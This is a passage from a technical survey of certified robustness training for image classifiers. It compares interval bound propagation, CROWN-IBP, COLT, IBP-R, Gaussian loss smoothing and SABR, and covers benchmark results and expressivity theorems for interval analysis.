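The zonotope excludes the point h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2, which made IBP fail on this example, because that point would require e₂ = −2. An attack on the hidden layer moves e in the direction that raises the loss and clips each entry to the range from −1 to 1. Here it would end at e₂ = −1, where the margin is 0.5, the true worst case. An unstable ReLU makes the zonotope looser. The ReLU's output lies in a band between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), and the zonotope needs a new entry of e for the position within the band. The attack can move to any position in the band, even if no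 image produces it.

The whole objective, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write it, is

κ · [ loss at the point attacked in the current shape + ρ · Σ max(0, −l) · max(0, u) ] + (1 − κ) · [ loss at the point attacked in the previous shape ] + λ · Σ|w|

The sum after ρ runs over the ReLUs of the next layer. Each product is zero for a stable ReLU and positive for an unstable one, so this term keeps the next shape tight. The last term penalizes large weights w. κ rises from 0 to 1 at the start of each stage, so training shifts gradually from one shape to the next.

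An attack may miss the worst point in a shape, so this loss may be lower than the worst-case loss. Researchers call such a loss unsound. A low value doesn't certify the network, so a verifier has to do that after training. Balunovic and Vechev first tried linear relaxations on each image. If that failed, they encoded the last layer exactly for an integer programming solver, and then up to 50 more ReLUs after the last convolution. ETH Zurich (2020) warns users of the published code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

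COLT reached 78.4% standard and 60.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 71.5% and 54.0% for CROWN-IBP, a rare lead of more than six points on both measures. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) shows how much the hidden-layer attacks contributed. It reran COLT with a small convolutional network and four stages of 200 passes each, and certified accuracy rose from 40.0% after the first stage to 48.2%, 57.7% and 59.6% after the next three. The paper's own variant adds a term that keeps the network's output probabilities similar at the original and attacked points, mainly for images the network misclassifies. This raised certified accuracy to 62.8% but lowered standard accuracy somewhat.

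COLT did much worse at 8/255, with 51.7% standard and 27.5% certified accuracy. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) points to a likely weakness: training against attacks inside a loose relaxation does not necessarily tighten it, because strong attacks are easy to find there and lie far from its boundary. Larger radii make more ReLUs unstable and the relaxation looser.

COLT was also awkward to use, because each stage had its own training radius and its own ρ. De Palma and colleagues later showed that the stages were not essential. Their method, IBP-R, attacks only the image, but in a ball at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to certify. It applies the same kind of ReLU penalty as COLT to all layers at once, using IBP bounds, and drops the penalty on images where the attack succeeds. At 2/255 it averaged 78.2% standard and 62.0% certified accuracy in less than a third of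 COLT's training time. Some of the gain over COLT may come from the newer branch-and-bound verifier used to certify the networks.

### Repairing IBP

IBP and CROWN-IBP had needed up to 3,200 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, many of them for a warm-up that slowly increased ε. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues traced the long training to two problems that were easy to fix.

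One problem was that the initial weights could make the intervals much wider at each layer. If each unit in a layer has n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the layer multiplies the average interval width by n·m, and at the start of training the ReLU after it halves the width. The width therefore changes by a factor of n·m/2 per layer. With Xavier initialization, a standard method designed to keep ordinary signals stable, this factor is √n/4, which is 1.3 for a first layer with 27 inputs per unit but 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768. Shi and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes m equal to 2/n and the factor exactly 1.

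The other problem was dead units. A ReLU that is off throughout the ball outputs exactly 0, so its interval has no width, and lowering the IBP loss pushes units into this state. A network with too many dead units has little capacity. Shi and colleagues countered this by putting batch normalization after every convolution and every hidden fully connected layer, whereas earlier papers had used it in only some layers. Batch normalization shifts and rescales the values entering each ReLU to a standard mean and spread. In their seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, the share of ReLUs that were off throughout the ball fell from 91% to 76%.

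They also added two penalties during the warm-up. One applies when the average interval in a layer becomes more than twice as wide as at the input. The other applies when either the always-on or the always-off units contribute more than twice as much as the other group to the layer's mean or variance. Both penalties fall to zero as ε reaches its final value, after which the training is plain IBP.

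With these changes, 160 passes were enough. Over five runs at 8/255, the seven-layer network averaged 48.3% standard and 34.4% certified accuracy, and the best run reached 48.9% and 35.0%. Training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. Shi and colleagues estimated that the 3,200-pass version of CROWN-IBP took about 25 hours on four cards.

Most of the gain came from batch normalization. Under the same 160-pass schedule, the verified error was 69.43% without it, 69.21% with it in the convolutional layers only and 67.01% with it everywhere. Adding the new initialization and the two penalties together lowered the error to 65.58%, but adding the initialization alone raised it slightly, to 67.63%. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion reached only 69.67% on this schedule, worse than unmodified IBP on the same network. Its linear bounds may have helped largely by compensating for a poor start to training.

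Shi and colleagues' seven-layer network, now known as CNN7, became the common test network for later methods. It has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a hidden fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer. On CIFAR-10 it outperformed the two more elaborate architectures they tried, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt, though it beat the Wide-ResNet by only a third of a point. On TinyImageNet at 1/255 it reached 17.6% certified accuracy in 80 passes, while Xu and colleagues had reached 15.9% in 800.

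The repairs helped less at the small radius. At 2/255, the improved IBP reached 66.8% standard and 52.9% certified accuracy. CNN7 trained with CROWN-IBP and no fade to intervals reached 56.4% certified accuracy without loss fusion, but only 39.6% with it. Loss fusion reduces compute, but at this radius it removed most of the benefit of linear bounds.

### Which method won where

The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the three main methods. At 8/255, the CROWN-IBP figures are from Xu and colleagues, who used loss fusion, and the IBP figures are from the best of the five runs.

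| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| IBP, Shi and colleagues | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |

COLT has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255, by 6.5 points, and the lowest at 8/255, where it trails the improved IBP by 7.5 points. Part of its lead at 2/255 may come from the verifier, because Balunovic and Vechev used an integer programming solver, while the other two rows rely on the bounds from training. Switching from intervals to a complete verifier had added almost six points for Gowal and colleagues' IBP network at 2/255. But the verifier doesn't affect standard accuracy, and COLT's is nearly twelve points higher than IBP's at 2/255. The verifier also can't explain COLT's result at 8/255, where it came last despite using the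 stronger one.

COLT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is only about four points below that of De Palma's 2026 network, which reached 64.4% on 500 test images. Researchers began to explain the reversal between the two radii only in 2021, when they looked at how easily gradient descent can minimize each kind of loss.

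## 2021 to 2025: why looser bounds train better, and what they cannot represent

In 2021 two teams argued that tight relaxations do badly because their losses are hard for gradient descent to minimize. A later team tested this idea by smoothing the losses. Meanwhile, theorists asked whether interval bounds would limit a network even if training worked perfectly.

### The paradox in numbers

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared the tightness of very different relaxations. They took an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way and tried to certify the test images with each relaxation at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified percentage against radius, so a relaxation that certified every image at every radius would score 7. They then trained the same small convolutional network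 with each relaxation and certified it at a radius of 0.3, using the relaxation it had been trained with.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, no fade to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bounds | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and keeps the exact linear formulas everywhere else. It is never looser than IBP, which makes its result the most telling one in the table. Take the weights with which IBP certifies the most images. With those same weights, hBox certifies at least as many, so a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Real training did worse, which suggests that good weights exist and gradient descent doesn't find them. (Strictly, the argument covers only the images used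 in training.)

Whether looser bounds train better depends on the perturbation radius. On a fully connected MNIST network at radius 0.1, Wong and Kolter's bounds gave 92.5% certified accuracy, CROWN 91.6% and IBP 89.5%. At 0.3 the figures were 64.2%, 57.3% and 74.0%. The 74.0% was the best of ten IBP runs, which averaged 70.7%, about the same as the 70.5% that CROWN-IBP reached in a single run. On the convolutional network, IBP averaged 86.1%, clearly ahead of the linear bounds.

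### A bound that jumps

Jovanović and colleagues proposed that two other properties matter besides tightness. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bound. Their example has one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable number w, and an output that we can treat as a margin:

margin = ReLU(x + w) + 1

For any w between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input runs from w − 1 to w + 1, so the unit is unstable. The ReLU reaches 0 somewhere in this range, so the smallest margin is exactly 1. If w is 0 or less, CROWN's lower line has slope 0 and the bound on the margin is 1. If w is above 0, the line has slope 1 and the bound is (w − 1) + 1 = w.

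| w | True smallest margin | IBP | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As w passes 0, CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0. With a single rival class, the loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.69. Gradient descent gets no warning, since the gradient describes only the slope at the current weights. It gets no help afterwards either: above 0 the bound rises with w, so the gradient pushes w further up, away from the edge it has just crossed. In this tiny case w simply climbs to 1 and recovers. In a large network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, the weights may end up somewhere worse. (IBP is exact in this example, but only because the network has a single hidden unit.)

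The hBox bound instead jumps when a ReLU becomes stable and the exact formula replaces the interval. CROWN-IBP has the same jumps as CROWN because it uses CROWN's rule for the output. IBP's bounds never jump. Wong and Kolter's bounds don't either, because their slope u/(u − l) reaches 0 or 1 exactly when the ReLU becomes stable.

Wong and Kolter's bounds are therefore both tight and continuous, and they still train badly at large radii. To account for this, Jovanović and colleagues introduced sensitivity, a measure of how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose we shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction. IBP's bounds then consist of straight pieces. With Wong and Kolter's bounds, the slope u/(u − l) is a fraction with δ in both its top and its bottom. The next layer adds up many such fractions with different denominators, and putting them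 over a common denominator multiplies the degree of the polynomials by the number of units. For a network with M units per layer the degree can reach

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

where B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. In the fully connected network above, B is 3 and the widest layer has 400 units, so the formula gives more than a trillion. That is a ceiling for the worst case, and the actual loss may be much simpler. But a function of high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

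### How the two teams measured it

To look for jumps in practice, Jovanović and colleagues paused training every 50 steps and moved the weights a short way back and forth along the gradient. They computed the loss at 500 points on this line and counted a jump wherever the loss changed more than ten times as much as it did on either side. With hBox, jumps were common early in training and became rarer as the ReLUs stabilized. CROWN kept more unstable ReLUs and had more jumps later.

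Their evidence on sensitivity is weaker. They evaluated the worst-case formula during training, counting only the layers that still had unstable ReLUs, but did not measure how rough the loss was. They also plotted gradient descent getting stuck on two very small random networks, which they chose from a larger sample as the best illustrations of the problem.

In their most direct test, they deliberately worsened IBP's bounds. Widening the interval at every ReLU by 2 on each side lowered certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network to 73.4%. In other versions, the widening varied between 0 and 2 and jumped as the weights changed. These versions were all tighter than the constant one and about equally tight, but some jumped more often than others. The one with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, so the benefit of its extra tightness outweighed the harm from a few discontinuities. Certified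 accuracy fell to 24.9% with 300 times as many jumps, and to 11.3% with 1,000 times as many, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Since these versions were similarly tight, the jumps must have caused most of the drop.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (NeurIPS 2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. To measure smoothness, they recorded how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed from one training step to the next. The initial loss was 0.85 with Wong and Kolter's bounds and 1.64 with IBP. But the loss under IBP varied little throughout training, while the tighter bounds gave large variations and unstable gradients. IBP finished with a verified error of 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for Wong and Kolter's bounds and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP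 without the fade.

They traced the roughness to the coefficients c that a linear bound gives the input values. In their theorem, how fast c changes with the weights limits how much the loss gradient can change between two steps. IBP has no such coefficients, so this upper limit is much smaller. Jovanović and colleagues objected that the theorem assumes a loss without jumps. It therefore doesn't apply to CROWN, CROWN-IBP or hBox, which are most of the cases that need explaining.

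Lee and colleagues also built a training method meant to combine tight bounds with a smooth loss. It works like CROWN-IBP but chooses the lower line of each unstable ReLU differently. Each slope starts at a random value between 0 and 1, and one large gradient step in the direction that tightens the bound pushes it to 0 or 1. Most slopes end at 0, which keeps the coefficients steadier. Setting every slope to 0 also gave a smooth loss, but the bounds were looser and the networks worse. The table gives verified errors (lower is better) for a small CIFAR-10 network.

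| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no fade | Wong and Kolter's bounds | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

The new method was best or close to best at every radius, as expected if both properties matter. At 8/255, however, its best network had a verified error of 68.44%, higher than the 66.94% that CROWN-IBP had already reached with the usual fade to intervals. Lee and colleagues took the fade's success as further evidence that both properties matter, since the fade brings in IBP's smoother loss as the radius grows.

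### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and roughness cause the paradox, removing them should let tight relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried this. They replaced the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is normal noise with standard deviation σ

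With σ = 0.1, the averaging turns the jump in CROWN's bound in the one-unit example into a slope. The averaged bound is 0.98 at w = −0.2, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.22 at w = 0.2. At w = 0.1 it now slopes down towards the better side of the edge, whereas before it sloped up. Balauca and colleagues proved that the smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local optima shallower.

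The noise has to be the right size. On a small network, noise with σ = 0.000001 left an unwanted local minimum in CROWN's loss, and σ = 0.00005 removed it. With σ = 0.0005, the loss was almost flat and no longer useful for finding good weights.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the team estimated it in two ways. One, called PGPE, draws random weight changes e at each step, computes the loss at θ + e and at θ − e, and moves the weights along each e in proportion to the difference, without using ordinary gradients. They tested it on CNN3, a network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and certified all the networks with the same complete verifier. The table gives certified accuracy.

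| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP does best in every row with ordinary gradients, but CROWN does with PGPE. This reversal is good evidence that the optimizer matters, but part of it comes from IBP getting worse under PGPE. PGPE is a weak optimizer because with 256 samples it explores only 128 directions at a time, in a space of at least 5,000 dimensions. The PGPE runs also started from an adversarially trained network, which may have put IBP at a disadvantage because such networks typically have very loose intervals. Smoothed CROWN beats IBP trained with ordinary gradients only at the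 two small radii.

PGPE can also train on bounds that have no usable gradient, such as those from α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten each bound. On a network with 1,100 weights, training with α-CROWN gave 85.15% certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.1, against 85.00% with CROWN, a difference of 15 test images. Training took a lot of compute for networks of this size. One CNN3 run with 256 samples took 304 GPU-hours, and some experiments took more than a week on eight GPUs.

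The other estimate, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But it does not remove jumps, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-unit example, the gradient is 0 on one side of the edge and 1 on the other, so the average still pushes w up. The proof about smoothed losses therefore does not explain RGS's results, although averaging can help with other kinds of roughness.

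RGS made larger networks possible. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP, a later method that blends an adversarial loss with an IBP loss, represents the best interval-based methods.

| Network | Weights | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
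| CNN5 | 281,000 | CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | CROWN with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 63.24% |

CROWN with RGS was the best method on both smaller networks, leading MTL-IBP by about one point on CNN5 and three on CNN5-L. The CNN5-L it trained also beat an IBP-trained CNN7 with 14 times as many weights. However, CROWN without smoothing was already almost eight points ahead of IBP on CNN5, and RGS added less than two, so the paradox that looser bounds train better was already mostly absent at this radius and network size.

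At 8/255, where IBP has always been strongest, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25% on CNN5 and plain IBP 29.12%. Starting RGS from the IBP-trained weights gave only 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more ReLUs unstable and that certifying such a network takes stronger regularization than CROWN provides. If so, hard optimization explains only part of the paradox, and the narrow intervals that IBP favors are an advantage at large radii, though they greatly reduce accuracy at small ones. They could not train CNN7 because CROWN's bounds take too much computation for a network of that size.

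### Any continuous function has a network with good interval bounds

The work on training leaves open whether interval bounds limit what a network can achieve. In one sense they don't. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ above 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds match the true minimum and maximum of f to within δ on every box of inputs inside the region.

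The result concerns the choice of network, since two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. Take a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic bounds the first expression between −1 and 2. In the second, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so 1 minus it lies between −1 and 1, and the outer ReLU cuts this to the correct range of 0 to 1.

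The proof uses the same kind of clipping. It cuts the range of f into slices of height δ/2, builds a small network for each slice out of bumps placed on a fine grid of inputs, and clips each network's output to lie between 0 and 1. For any box of inputs, the networks for slices well below the values of f on that box output exactly 1, and those for slices well above output exactly 0. At most four slices are uncertain, two at the lower end and two at the upper, so each bound is off by at most δ.

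So for any accurate network whose robustness only a complete verifier can prove, there is another network that is about as accurate and that intervals alone can certify. The theorem gives no way to train this second network and no useful limit on its size. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with only two points per input value has more than 10⁹²⁴ points.

Wang (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem from ReLU to other well-behaved activation functions and showed that two hidden layers are enough. But Wang also proved that no efficient procedure can construct such networks in general, whatever relaxation it uses. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that use floating-point arithmetic, as real computers do.

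### Three points that intervals cannot handle exactly

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict this. Its dataset has three points on a line, and the network's output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust around each point at every radius below 1. The paper proves that no ReLU network, of any size or shape, allows interval analysis to certify all three points at every such radius.

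To prove this, suppose a network f did allow it. Its output would be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. The proof uses the following lemma: if a ReLU network gives the same output v at both ends of an interval, then its interval bounds on some smaller interval strictly inside that one include v. Applied to f with v = 0, the lemma gives an interval inside (−1, 1) whose bounds include 0. That interval fits within a radius below 1 around the middle point, and widening the input interval can only widen the bounds. Interval analysis therefore fails at that radius, which contradicts the assumption.

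The lemma holds because interval analysis does not track which values occur together. Suppose the output is the sum of two hidden values, which equal a and v − a at one end of the input interval and b and v − b at the other. Interval analysis must include the midpoint of each value's range, and these midpoints also add up to v. Because they lie inside the ranges, a slightly smaller input interval still includes them. The full proof applies this reasoning to each operation, working back to the input.

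Interval bounds can be loose even for a simple network. The function 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, which is positive on (−1, 1). For inputs between −r and r, each ReLU lies between 0 and r, so the interval lower bound is 1 − 2r. Interval bounds can therefore certify x = 0 only for radii below 0.5, although the true limit is 1.

A different network gets much closer. A step that rises from 0 to 2 between x₀ and x₁ can be written as

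2 − ReLU(2 − 2 · ReLU(x − x₀)/(x₁ − x₀))

A network can compute a step that rises from 0 to 2 between −1.05 and −0.95, subtract a second such step that rises between 0.95 and 1.05, and subtract 1. Both steps are constant within 0.9 of each of the points −2, 0 and 2, and their interval bounds there are exact, so the output is exactly 1 around 0 and −1 around −2 and 2. With steeper steps, the same construction works for any fixed radius below 1. The two theorems are therefore compatible, since each such radius has a network that works but no single network works for all of them.

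Depth matters here because each step uses two ReLUs in succession. For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues proved a stronger limit. They placed points 2 apart with alternating classes and showed that interval bounds cannot certify such a network at radius α once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), which is nine points at a radius of 0.5. Some one-hidden-layer networks are nevertheless robust on these points.

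### Tighter relaxations have limits too

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied functions made of finitely many linear pieces and asked which of them other relaxations can handle exactly. They call the analysis of a network precise if its bounds equal the true minimum and maximum for every box of inputs.

Given the right network, interval bounds can be precise for every piecewise linear function of one input that only rises or only falls. They cannot be precise for some convex functions, such as |x|. CROWN-style linear bounds and Wong and Kolter's triangle relaxation can be precise for all the convex ones. Relaxations that treat several ReLUs jointly can be precise for every piecewise linear function of one input.

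With two or more inputs, no relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can give exact bounds on every box, even for max(x, y), the larger of two numbers. The obvious network for it is y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the true range is 0 to 1, but interval bounds give 0 to 2. The triangle relaxation has the upper bound (x + y + 1)/2, so it gives 0 to 1.5. Other networks for max can narrow the gap, but none can close it for every box. Yet the exact range is easy to compute. Because max(x, y) never falls when an input rises, its values at the lowest and highest corners of the box are its minimum and maximum.

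### What this implies for images

The theorem of Mirman and colleagues doesn't support their argument that it helps to explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% when ordinary networks had passed 95%. Certified training requires a proof at only one fixed radius, and the margin only has to be positive, so slightly imprecise bounds are enough. If images of different classes lie more than twice that radius apart, the positive theorem guarantees that some network classifies them correctly and that interval bounds can prove it. The limit for networks with one hidden layer doesn't apply to CNN7, which has six.

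None of the theorems gives a certified accuracy that a network of practical size could reach on new images. The positive theorem allows networks far too large to build, and it applies to any function we choose, including one that memorizes the training images and fails on all others. The negative theorems show only that some precision is always lost, not how much this lowers certified accuracy on photographs.

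Baader and colleagues proved that, for convex functions of one input, the triangle relaxation is precise for exponentially more networks than CROWN-style lines are. They conjectured that training with tighter relaxations would therefore give gradient descent more good networks to find, if someone could solve the optimization problems. The smoothing results on CNN5 and CNN5-L at 2/255 are consistent with this, but those networks have less than a tenth of CNN7's weights.

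## 2022: SABR trains on a small box around an attack

Training on a certified loss constrains a network until the loss's own bounds can certify it, but a strong verifier can certify a less constrained network. By 2022, branch-and-bound verifiers could handle much larger networks than before, and two teams designed training methods that rely on them. Like COLT, both methods train on an unsound loss and leave the proof to a verifier.

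### IBP-R: a wider attack and a penalty

IBP-R, with which De Palma and colleagues simplified COLT, came out in June 2022. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, its loss for one image is

κ · [ loss at the attacked image + ρ · Σ ½ · max(0, −l) · max(0, u) ] + (1 − κ) · loss at the original image

Here l and u are the IBP limits on the input of a ReLU, and the sum runs over all layers. For an unstable ReLU, ½ · |l| · u is the area of the triangle in Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The area is 1 if the input runs from −1 to 2, and 0.1 if it runs from −0.1 to 2. As in COLT, the penalty pushes units towards stability. The weight κ rises from 0 to 1 during the first part of training, while the radius of the attack grows from 0 to its final value.

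With that final value, the attack searches a ball 2.1 times as wide as the one to certify at 2/255, and 1.6 or 1.7 times as wide at 8/255. A network that withstands attacks at 4.2/255 probably has a comfortable margin at 2/255, so the verifier can prove robustness even with somewhat loose bounds.

The verifier had up to 30 minutes per image. On the first 500 test images, excluding those the network misclassified, it took an average of 113 seconds at 2/255 and left 5.7% of the images undecided. At 8/255 it took 237 seconds and left 12.6% undecided. These times were measured with a faster rule for choosing which ReLU to split. The rule estimates how much each unstable unit's upper line loosens the bound and splits the unit with the largest estimate. It needs only one backward pass, whereas the best earlier rule computed new bounds for candidate splits.

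De Palma and colleagues also retrained COLT and certified it with the same verifier as IBP-R. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 61.9%, compared with the 60.5% that Balunovic and Vechev had reported and 62.0% for IBP-R. So nearly all of IBP-R's apparent gain in certified accuracy came from the verifier, and its real advantage was faster training. At 8/255, IBP-R reached 27.9% and the retrained COLT 28.7%, both far below the 35.0% of the improved IBP, though the improved IBP used a network with eight times as many weights.

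### SABR, step by step

In October 2022, Müller and colleagues presented SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. It trains with IBP, but sends only a small part of the ball through the network. For each training image it works as follows:

1. PGD starts at a random point in the ball, takes eight steps and returns an attacked image x*.
2. The radius of the small box is τ = λε. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same throughout training.
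3. The attacked image usually lies at the edge of the ball, where a box around it would stick out. SABR therefore moves every pixel value inward, if necessary, until it is at least τ from the edge. This gives the centre x′ of the box.
4. IBP propagates the box with centre x′ and radius τ through the network, and the resulting lower limits on the margins go into the cross-entropy loss.

With λ = 1 the box fills the ball, and SABR is the same as IBP training. As λ approaches 0 the box shrinks to a point, and SABR turns into PGD training. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.4 for TinyImageNet and 0.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even with λ = 0.7, the box takes up only about one part in 10⁴⁷⁶ of the ball's volume, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

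For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also uses ReLU shrinking. If the input to an unstable ReLU has an upper bound of u, IBP gives the output the interval from 0 to u. SABR shortens this to 0 to 0.8u, which also narrows the intervals in later layers.

In the two-pixel example, the image is (1, 0), ε is 0.5 and the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, which equals 2x₂ + 1.5 inside the ball. The attack lowers x₂ to −0.5. The margin doesn't depend on x₁, so suppose that x₁ stays at 1 and the attack ends at (1, −0.5). With λ = 0.5, τ is 0.25, and the centre of the small box moves up to (1, −0.25) to keep the box inside the ball. The box covers x₁ from 0.75 to 1.25 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0. IBP gives h₁ the centre 0.75 and h₂ the centre 1.25, both with radius 0.5. The margin has centre 0.75 − 1.25 + 1.5 = 1 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its lower limit is 0.

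| Method | Lower value of the margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (λ = 0) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| SABR (λ = 0.5) | 0 | 0.69 |
| IBP (λ = 1) | −0.5 | 0.97 |

In this example the limit is 0.5 − λ, so increasing λ moves the loss smoothly from the attack's value to IBP's.

### An unsound loss and a valid certificate

The SABR loss in the table is higher than the true worst-case loss, which here equals the attack's 0.47, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(−x). The margin is 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, so the network is not robust. From x = 0.3, PGD moves right because the margin falls in that direction, and it ends at x = 1. With λ = 0.2, SABR propagates the interval from 0.6 to 1 and finds a lower limit of 1 on the margin. The resulting loss is 0.31, while the true worst-case loss is 1.31. ReLU shrinking can also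 make the loss too low, because it cuts off outputs that the network may produce.

The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the whole ball of radius ε after training. Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that can bound several ReLUs jointly. If the training loss doesn't reflect a weakness, the verifier either fails to certify the image or finds the adversarial example, but it doesn't issue a false certificate.

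To test how well the small box approximates the full ball, Müller and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks, for which an integer programming solver can compute the exact worst case. On 100 test images, the SABR bounds often missed the true worst case, but on average they were closer to it than either the IBP bounds or the results of a PGD attack much stronger than the one used in training.

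### Why small boxes stay small

Müller and colleagues treat the centre and the radius of the margin's interval as two competing parts of the loss. A better centre makes the network more accurate at the attacked image, while a smaller radius requires it to ignore features that change quickly with the input. A smaller box reduces the radius, which leaves the network freer to be accurate. In the two-pixel example, the radius is proportional to λ because no ReLU is unstable. Müller and colleagues argue that in a real network the radius shrinks faster than λ does.

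Each linear layer multiplies the radius by a factor, the sum of the absolute weights that feed a unit, so the box grows exponentially with depth. Müller and colleagues say that most layers have a factor between 10 and 100, but their measurements at 2/255 are often lower. In a PGD-trained CNN7, the average factors ranged from 4.6 to 40. In a SABR-trained CNN7, they ranged from 0.7 to 5.6 in the five convolutional layers and from 20 to 34 in the two fully connected layers. Even a factor of 5 in each of seven layers would multiply the radius by about 78,000, ignoring the reduction from the ReLUs.

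Shrinking a box by some factor shrinks the output of a linear layer by the same factor, so any extra benefit from a small box must come from the ReLUs. A ReLU that is on throughout its box keeps the radius, and one that is off throughout reduces it to zero. An unstable ReLU whose input has centre c and radius δ outputs the interval from 0 to c + δ, which has radius (c + δ)/2. Take four units with centres −1, −1, −1 and 1. If every input radius is 0.5, the output radii are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.125. If every input radius is 2, all four units are unstable and the output radii are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 0.75. Making the input boxes four times as wide therefore makes the output boxes six times as wide on average.

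The theorem in the paper says when this happens. The average output radius grows with δ at the rate

½ · (share of unstable units) + (share of units that are always on)

When the input radius δ increases a little, some units that were off become unstable, which raises the rate at which the average output radius grows, and some that were on become unstable, which lowers it. The rate rises overall if more units have their centre at −δ than at +δ. The theorem therefore assumes that centres at −z are more common than centres at +z for every z > 0. Under this assumption, the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius.

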